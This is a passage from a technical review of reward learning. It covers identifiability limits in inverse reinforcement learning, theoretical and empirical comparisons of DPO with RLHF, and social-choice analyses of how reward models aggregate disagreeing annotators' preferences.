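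*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post connected with the paper, points out that the choice between two physical theories makes no practical difference if their predictions are always identical. With the smoker, the choice does matter, because a machine trying to help him has to decide whether to buy him cigarettes or hide them.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If the measure also counts computing time, the indifferent explanation is still about as simple as the policy alone. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex excludes the explanations in the table, but not a mixture that is indifferent in half of all situations and fully rational in the other half.

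Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that reward learning needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others make mistakes. The logistic choice rule is one such assumption, because it treats more frequent choices as better. A very weak assumption is enough to rule out the anti-rational explanation, which nobody believes. Cases like the smoker's are difficult because two plausible assumptions give opposite answers.

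These cases matter more when a machine can influence people. Suppose it shows someone manipulative advertisements and the person buys the product. The purchase fits two explanations. If the machine is designed to assume that people always choose rationally, it will infer that the person likes the product. If it is designed to assume that manipulation can disable judgment, it can infer that the person's wants stayed the same and their planner changed.

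### When the behavioural model is nearly right

In practice, developers pick a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model are harmless. They assume unlimited data, from which the learner finds a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the model were right. An error is harmless if every reward function the learner could find this way is good enough. They count a reward function as good enough if it has the same best policies as the true one or, under a second standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

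The results cover three common models of human behaviour. In the plain logistic model, people estimate the value of each action as if they will choose perfectly afterwards, while in the entropy-regularised model they allow for their own later randomness.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose the best action | None | None |
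| Plain logistic choice | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature |
| Entropy-regularised choice | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong temperature is harmless by these standards because it multiplies every gap in value by the same number. If a person is careful at work and careless at home, no single temperature is right for both. The plain logistic model still gets the best policies right but may rank the others wrongly. It may get even the best policy wrong when people make a mistake more often than not. For example, if the smoker would be better off not smoking but lights up nine times in ten, his most frequent action is not his best one.

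Errors in the discount factor are much more dangerous. Suppose a worker can take a job that pays 10 now or a course that pays 12 a year later. The worker's discount factor is 0.89, so the worker values the course at 0.89 × 12 = 10.68 and prefers it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could infer that the course pays 11.87, which is nearly right. But the observer could equally well infer that the course costs 900 now and pays 1,011.87 a year later, since 0.9 × 1,011.87 − 900 is also 10.68. At the true discount factor, these inferred rewards make the course worth only 0.56, which is less than the job pays.

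An observer who assumed the true discount factor, 0.89, could also infer large amounts that cancel, but these would do no harm because they would cancel at that value. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, is unsafe for all three models, as long as actions affect what happens next. They measure the difference between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where opposite reward functions are 1 apart. With even a tiny error, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

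The same is true of errors about the environment. Suppose a step on a slippery floor goes straight ahead, off to the left or off to the right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 3 points for going straight and none for going to either side. Another takes away 3 points for going straight and gives 3 for going to either side. Both average 1 point per step, so they predict the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first gives 3 points per step and the second takes away 3. Even if the observer is only slightly wrong about how slippery the floor is, larger rewards of the same kind produce an equally large difference.

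These errors, like the ambiguities that remain under a correct model, do less damage if the machine only has to act in the environment where it learned. A machine that still assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when it plans would choose the course, as the worker does, because its planning error cancels its learning error. If somebody corrected only the discount factor, the machine would choose the job.

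The proofs also concern the worst reward function that fits, which may contain extremely large rewards that cancel out. Excluding such functions can help. For instance, if rewards cannot depend on where a step ends, the slippery floor causes no such confusion. But this only works if the true reward function obeys the same restriction, and Skalse and Abate find that restrictions leave their overall conclusions mostly unchanged. They cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

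Observers also have to estimate a person's policy from a limited number of choices. Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in this estimate can lead to nearly opposite inferred rewards under any continuous model (one where small changes in reward cause only small changes in behaviour). At a temperature of 1, somebody who values tea at 0.01 more than coffee picks tea 50.25% of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Getting the wrong drink lowers the person's reward by only 0.01 in this case, but if their temperature is really 1,000, the same percentages imply a loss of 10.

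### Acting on a set of possible rewards

Most reward-learning methods pick one of the reward functions that fit the data, more or less arbitrarily, and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping all of them. They treat each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison, as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. The machine then takes the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose two reward functions remain:

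| Option | Value under one reward function | Value under the other | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 3 |

A machine that picks one reward function will choose A or B and may lose 10. Option C is not the best under either reward function, but a machine that chooses it loses at most 3. Lazzati and Metelli use this maximum loss of 3 to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the decision, so developers can see whether they need more evidence before they let the machine act.

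The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is among those that remain, and a wrong behavioural model may already have excluded it. If the machine assumes nothing about the planner, it can't exclude any reward function, and must again choose between tea and coffee at random.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume less than a full behavioural model. Their method is given an upper limit on how much value each of several imperfect demonstrators loses compared with the best policy. Each limit rules out some reward functions, however the demonstrator makes decisions. Kim and colleagues prove that even if no demonstrator is close to the best policy, the limits can be enough to find reward functions under which that policy is optimal. This requires the demonstrators to behave differently enough for the limits to rule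 out every badly wrong reward function.

The limits have to be right. If a developer says that the smoker loses at most 2 points a day through his habits, but he really loses 5, the method rules out his true reward function. Such a limit is a normative assumption, since somebody has to know how badly people are doing before the method can infer what they want. The method also needs a rule for choosing among the remaining reward functions, because a reward function that rewards everything equally satisfies every limit.

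### When an agent's beliefs are unknown

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal and how it plans, the observer may not be able to infer the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions under familiar conditions and maximizes a goal the observer can measure. The observer wants to know what the AI will do under new conditions.

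In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Among its usual patients, treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B 40%. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. The AI has learned some model of what causes what, and at least two such models fit all the earlier data:

| | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, under both models | 60% | 40% |
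| New patients, under one model | 80% | 20% |
| New patients, under the other model | 40% | 80% |

The AI will choose A under one model and B under the other, and its past behaviour does not show which model it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which past behaviour rules out a decision under a known intervention like this drug. Roughly, ruling out a decision is easier if the new conditions were already common in the earlier data, and data from several environments can rule out more decisions. If the AI learns that part of its environment has changed but not how, no amount of earlier data rules out any decision. Past behaviour also cannot show whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. It does put some limits on how much harm the AI believes it causes.

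These results assume that the AI pursues the goal the observer measures. If it pursues a different goal that usually agrees with the measured one, the predictions are weaker, and if the relationship between the two goals is completely unknown, nothing can be predicted. When the observer is studying a person, it has to infer what the person wants, what they believe and how they plan, all at once. For example, someone who smokes may enjoy smoking, be addicted to it, or think it is harmless.

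### What other evidence adds

If the smoker says that he wants to quit, his speaking is also an action, so in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework an indifferent or anti-rational planner can explain his words as easily as his smoking. Most people would take his words as strong evidence that he is addicted, but to learn from them, an observer has to assume that people usually know what they want and say so. This normative assumption is reasonable but sometimes fails. People's answers about their values can depend on the order of the questions, and the smoker may say that he wants to quit only because his doctor expects it.

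Psychology can supply more realistic planners. Somebody may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this pattern because it makes value fall quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. The three common models cannot, because they all assume a constant discount factor. Researchers have developed reward-learning methods for people who discount hyperbolically and for people who are sensitive to risk. A better planner improves predictions, but it does not show whether the patient choice or the impatient one reflects what the person really wants. Another approach is to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and ran into serious practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate.

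Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and decides to call instead of folding. She may want the money and think her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, the version that wants money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, while the version that wants to flatter Bob would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below half.

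Anyone who could read the program would know what Alice wants, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that, but a brain has no such labels. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes interpreted Armstrong's view as being that even a perfect model of the brain would not help without a function that extracts beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

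## Preference training as classification

Chatbot developers who use RLHF usually set these difficulties aside and fit the reward model as if people chose by the logistic rule. The reinforcement learning that follows takes a lot of computation, because the language model has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. Developers also have to tune several sensitive settings.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reduce the whole procedure to classification. The method, DPO, trains the language model itself to predict which of two answers a person preferred. It needs no separate reward model and generates no new answers during training. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) note in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that companies and open-source developers have used it to align models quickly and cheaply.

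### From reward to classification in four steps

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let π_ref be the reference model, usually the language model before preference training. RLHF looks for the policy π whose answers have the highest average value of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

The second term is the penalty for leaving the reference model, and β sets its weight. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The derivation then goes as follows:

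1. The best policy has an exact formula, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective shows that any policy π scores β log Z(x) minus β times its KL divergence from π*. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π is π*.
2. Nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
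3. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels. At a temperature of 1, P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))), where s(y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).
4. DPO puts the model in training in place of π* and adjusts it to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. This is the usual loss for a two-way classifier.

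Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives them equally often. A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and β is 0.5. The formula in the first step multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.4, so the best policy gives A 88% of the time.

DPO finds the same policy without using the rewards. People prefer A 73% of the time, and the loss is smallest when the formula in the third step also gives 73%. This requires 0.5 times the logarithm of the policy's odds to equal 1, so the odds are again e². The trained model therefore gives A more often than people prefer it. With a β of 1, it would give A 73% of the time, and with a β of 2, only 62%.

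Almost any policy has some reward function that explains it. This ambiguity causes trouble in inverse reinforcement learning, but here it allows a search over policies to replace a search over reward functions. The rewards are known only up to a constant for each prompt, which doesn't matter because people only compare answers to the same prompt.

### When the reduction is exact

With enough data and training, DPO finds the best policy for people's true rewards if three conditions hold:

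- People's choices follow the logistic rule, with finite gaps in reward.
- The language model can express the best policy.
- The comparisons cover all the answers that matter.

DPO and RLHF can agree even when the logistic rule is wrong. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever some finite reward function fits the comparisons best. If the logistic rule is wrong, both methods optimize the same inaccurate rewards, so their agreement is not evidence that the rewards are right.

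### Preferences that look certain

If people always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap between them grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. DPO therefore pushes the probability of B towards zero, however heavily β weights the KL penalty.

An uncertain preference can look certain in a small sample. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time and the data contain three comparisons of the two. There is a 51% chance that all three favour A, which would make the preference look certain. Many datasets contain only one comparison for each pair, so every preference in them looks certain.

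Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three answers with one comparison of each pair, in which A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO converged to always giving A at every penalty weight they tried. They think RLHF is more robust in practice because developers deliberately keep the reward model from fitting the data perfectly, which keeps its rewards finite.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO), aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. If A always beats B and the two start out equally likely, IPO produces A 73% of the time at a penalty weight of 0.5 and 52% at a weight of 5. DPO produces A 100% of the time at both weights. The results differ because IPO maximizes the probability of winning a comparison, which cannot exceed 1, whereas the reward in DPO has no upper limit.

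These tests used a table of probabilities rather than a language model. A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so it can't fit each comparison separately, and developers can stop training early. The problem may therefore be milder in practice, but the penalty weight still doesn't control the result the way the derivation suggests.

### Answers missing from the data

Now suppose there are three equally likely answers, and people have compared only A and B. As before, A is worth 1 more than B and β is 0.5. The DPO loss depends only on the odds between A and B, so it is smallest for any policy that makes A 7.4 times as likely as B:

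| | A | B | C | Penalty in the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 58.7% | 7.9% | 33.3% | 0.11 |
| Another policy | 8.8% | 1.2% | 90.0% | 0.37 |

RLHF has no comparisons for C either, so its reward model has to extrapolate. But RLHF computes the penalty from answers the model gives, so it penalizes a shift towards C. DPO computes its loss only on the recorded answers, so it does not penalize the shift. Offline methods such as DPO train on a fixed set of comparisons, while online methods also train on new answers from the model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier proof by Yuda Song and colleagues that offline methods need the data to cover more answers than online methods do.

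DPO can make a preferred answer less likely. If the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B both start at 10%, moving them to 4% and 0.5% reduces the loss, because A becomes eight times as likely as B. The probability they lose goes to answers that nobody has compared.

### A model that cannot express the best policy

The derivation treats the policy as a table in which training can set each probability separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer also changes others.

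Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a model that has a single parameter, θ. It gives three answers with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. The second answer is the best, but nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third. People prefer the first of these, so DPO raises θ. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the results are:

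| Answer | Reward | Probability at the start | After DPO | After RLHF with accurate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 33.3% | 86.7% | 0.1% |
| Second | 2 | 33.3% | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| Third | 0 | 33.3% | 11.7% | 2.3% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.95 |

DPO leaves this model worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data, perfect optimization, preferences that follow the logistic rule exactly, and a reference model that gives each answer often. If most of the comparisons had been between the first and second answers, DPO would have lowered θ and improved the model.

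In general, DPO is a misspecified estimator. It finds the reward function that best predicts the comparisons, out of those the language model can express, and gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often. If the language model cannot express the true reward function, the result depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect. RLHF with an accurate reward model avoids this problem because it compares policies by the rewards they earn.

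Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable correction to the reward of each answer in the data. It penalizes corrections that would change which policy RLHF chooses, at least for small changes to the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on some of the MMLU-Pro questions and tested it on others, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These results suggest that AuxDPO is useful, but exam scores are only indirect evidence about preferences, and the comparison did not include RLHF.

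RLHF can also fail if its reward model is too simple. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method does better with unlimited data:

| | Reward model can express the true rewards | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can express the best policy | Equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Language model cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

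They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters. To limit the language model, they froze the first half of its layers, and to limit the reward model, they trained only its last layers. RLHF did better than DPO when only the language model was limited, and worse when only the reward model was.

### Why methods that agree on paper differ in practice

In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did slightly better than reinforcement learning. Its summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

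Most later comparisons favoured online methods. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that the best approaches train on the model's own new answers and actively make bad answers less likely. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues observed that developers of the most capable models almost always used a reward model and online training.

This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, so generating new answers and scoring them with it adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF give the same result if the reward model and the language model can express the same reward functions and the language model can express the best policy.

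To find out why online and offline training differ in practice, they trained models from the Pythia family to summarize online posts. They used the DPO loss for both methods, so that only the data differed. For offline training they used human comparisons. For online training they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same checkpoint, and had the language model write 25 summaries of each post. The summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. GPT-4o judged the results, and online training won by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all the human comparisons or only a fraction.

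They then checked several possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Use the same form of penalty for both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra answers make optimization easier | Nearly triple the online training data | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Use comparisons from only one model | Online training still improved on DPO |
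| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | Test them on familiar kinds of answers too | They were already more accurate there |

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the reward model is more accurate, despite starting from the same network and learning from the same data, because judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a model can learn what counts as success by seeing that people prefer paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but to get through the maze it has to learn which way to turn at every square. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can find a good rule for judging. Reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are best under such simple rules, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

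If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. In one test, the models wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan, and online training added only about 1 percentage point. In another, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. Anyone who could compute this score would already know what to write, and online training added nothing.

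These tests support the explanation but don't settle it. Both tasks differ from ordinary summarization in other ways, and two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement. The experiments are also all about summaries. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion mathematically. A language model chooses one token at a time, so DPO has to learn the value of each token, which depends on the answers that might follow it. This value depends on the reference model as well as the reward, and it can be complicated even when the reward is simple. They prove this for a task with two-token answers, where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error of the best reward model shrinks like k log(d)/n, while the error of DPO shrinks only like d/n. Ignoring constants,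 if 10 of 10,000 features matter, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error. A reward-learning method fast enough to use has a weaker guarantee than the best reward model.

The equivalence of DPO and RLHF holds for exact solutions but may fail for approximate ones, as with vertex cover and independent set. Computing the reward function from a policy only requires taking a logarithm, while finding the best policy for a reward function requires reinforcement learning. DPO avoids reinforcement learning, but it has to learn the policy, which is the more complicated function, from the comparisons alone.

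### The question in 2026

By 2026 many methods combined features of DPO and RLHF. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference training between the two, because it keeps DPO's comparisons but applies them to the model's recent answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) lists nine such methods.

Some of the advantage of online training may come from the reward model rather than the new answers. In controlled experiments, Wenbo Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that an explicit preference model was a key factor. Zhang's method first trains such a model, then trains the language model offline on its probabilities. If the preference model gives answer A an 80% chance of beating answer B, the language model learns from that figure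 instead of a single recorded win. This also helps with preferences that only look certain.

Online training can also do worse. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO raised the benchmark score by about 0.6, while online DPO with the same external reward model changed it by no more than 0.2. The paper attributes this to online training repeatedly optimizing against the reward model's errors, while offline training uses the reward model only once, to label a fixed dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that when a weak model supplies the preferences, online training may do worse unless developers keep updating the reward model as the language model changes.

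The better method therefore seems to depend largely on how accurate the reward model is on the answers the language model learns to give. Cost also matters. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO with about 21,000 pairs to train AI agents that do research, because online training would have required many long, expensive runs.

### What the reduction leaves open

DPO optimizes for recorded preferences, and its derivation holds whether or not those preferences are mistaken. Suppose people choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 73% of the time. In the two-answer example, DPO and RLHF would then both produce a model that gives the wrong answer 88% of the time. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) finds in an economic model that RLHF can amplify errors in this way when the learned reward differs from true quality.

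The figure of 73% could also come from a hundred people who are all certain of their answer, 73 of whom prefer A and 27 of whom prefer B. The loss is the same as for one person who wavers between the two, so DPO would train the same model in both cases.

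## Learning from many people's preferences as voting

When annotators (the people who compare answers) disagree, fitting one reward model to their pooled choices settles the disagreement in some way, whether or not the developers meant it to. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, can show how. The annotators are the voters, the possible answers to a prompt are the candidates, and the fitted reward model is a voting rule, because its scores rank the candidates.

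### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by Borda count, a rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. On each ballot, a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it, and the candidate with the highest average wins. The theorem has four conditions:

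- There are finitely many answers, and every pair is equally likely to come up for comparison.
- The number of comparisons is unlimited.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, independently of the others.
- The loss includes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the case where a best fit exists without the penalty. If the model's predicted win rate for an answer, averaged over its rivals, differed from the real one, raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit, so the two must be equal at the best fit. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the real win rates. Ernst Zermelo had already found the key equation in 1929, in a paper on tournament results.

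Suppose 51% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 49% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the 51% | Points from the 49% | Average points | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.49 | 0.71 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | −0.80 |

The reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to B. It predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do. This error arises because everyone prefers B to C but only a slim majority prefers A to C, and no single set of scores fits all three results. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often and the penalty weight is 0.5, RLHF produces a model that gives B 78% of the time and A 19%.

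Whether B is the better answer depends on how strongly people feel. If the 51% rate A at 0.9 and B at 0.8, while the 49% rate A at 0 and B at 1, then A averages 0.46 and B averages 0.90. But people would give the same rankings if the 51% rated A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the 49% rated A at 0.1 and B at 0.2. In that case, A would average 0.56 and B would average 0.15.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Borda count gets the order right if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. It can get the order wrong when a minority cares a lot about one answer. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from users mostly from richer families. These users prefer other content to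 information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

The "voters" can also be the instructions given to annotators. In one public dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, and one trained on both halves did so 25% of the time.

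Developers don't have to use Borda count. Many replace people's votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many majority contests they win. Copeland's rule would elect A. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs loss functions whose best fits match several other classical voting rules.

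### Lies and near-copies

Some well-known weaknesses of Borda count carry over. If the 51% in the example pretend to rank A, C, B, then A gets 1.02 points, C gets 1.00 and B gets 0.98. Their favourite now wins because they lied about the other two. Changing the rule would not remove the problem entirely, because by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any rule that always picks one winner from rankings, and under which at least three candidates can win, either lets one voter dictate the winner or sometimes rewards lying.

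*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that nobody can manipulate. The rule picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so it would choose A 51% of the time and B 49%. Most paid annotators probably have little reason to lie, but a group that wanted a chatbot to favour its politics would have more.

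Another problem is that adding a near-copy of one answer can change which answer wins. Suppose A beats B by 51% to 49% when annotators see only those two. Adding C, a paraphrase of B with a small flaw that everybody notices, makes B win, even though C gives nobody a better option. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so the winner can depend on which versions were sampled.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have close neighbours. It guarantees that adding a near-copy hardly changes the rewards, provided people's preferences change gradually as the answers do. The guarantee doesn't apply if everybody reliably spots a tiny flaw, as in this example. Developers also have to decide how to measure the distance between answers.

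### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published the most famous result in social choice theory. It concerns rules that take a ranking from each of finitely many voters and return a single collective ranking. With at least two voters and three options, no such rule meets all of these conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* also sets out:

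- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concludes from this theorem that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. Arrow's theorem doesn't actually say anything about uniqueness, but reasonable rules do disagree. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with 23 voters:

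| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B.

So developers have to choose a rule and could reasonably be asked to say which one, as Mishra recommends. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that alignment to many people is impossible. In the idealized case, RLHF meets all of Arrow's conditions except independence, which it violates whenever adding C changes the order of A and B. Violating independence is not always bad. If 49% of people put a mediocre answer between B and A, that is some evidence that they see a large gap between B and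 A, unless the answer in between is only a paraphrase of B.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule takes only rankings as input. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that non-dictatorial rules become possible with richer information. For example, if people's utilities were known and comparable, ranking options by average utility would respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and order any two options using only people's utilities for those two.

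Mishra's stronger claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", relies on a theorem by Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule for choosing social outcomes can both respect all unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide some private matter. In Mishra's example, two annotators rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that it is hard to classify. One ranks them "hard to classify", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "hard to classify", "fascist". These rankings don't produce the conflict, because choosing "not fascist" overrides no unanimous preference and matches the wishes of the second annotator, whose choice the example protects. Sen's theorem is still true, but the conflict depends on people caring about each other's private choices. If users care only about the answers they get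 themselves, a chatbot can avoid it by answering each of them separately.

### When a reward model overrules everybody

Borda count always respects unanimous preferences, but real reward models may not, because they can't score each answer independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models whose score is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

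Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Two thirds of annotators value both equally, and the rest want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. They compare three answers, whose detail and warmth are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). In each pair, the larger group prefers the later answer and the smaller group the earlier one, so every comparison splits two to one. The best fit therefore spaces the scores evenly, at 0, 0.47 and 0.94. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.47 for detail and zero for warmth.

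Two new answers have features (1, 0) and (0, 2). Both groups prefer the second, but the reward model scores the first at 0.47 and the second at 0.

Ge and colleagues construct a case where the misranked pair is in the training data, and prove that the same failure can occur with any loss function of the usual convex kind. A model trained with such a loss function can also contradict the majority even when the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking that the model could express. They design a voting rule, based on Copeland's, that avoids both failures. The rule fills the ranking one place at a time, which makes it harder to fit into ordinary training than a loss function. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) identifies a wrong value in the proof of the impossibility theorem, but the theorem still holds when the value is corrected.

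A larger model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. For weighted sums, under suitable assumptions, they can restore unanimity by changing the data so that the differences between the compared answers all have the same size and are spread evenly across all directions. No feature is then neglected, but majority preferences can still lose.

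Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so this failure may matter little for ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Three principles will often favor the same answer, and a reward model that then picks the other one is hard to justify. These theorems show that failures can happen but not how often they do. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real deliberation data, where their method for fitting weighted sums violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than the standard method.

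### How much welfare is lost

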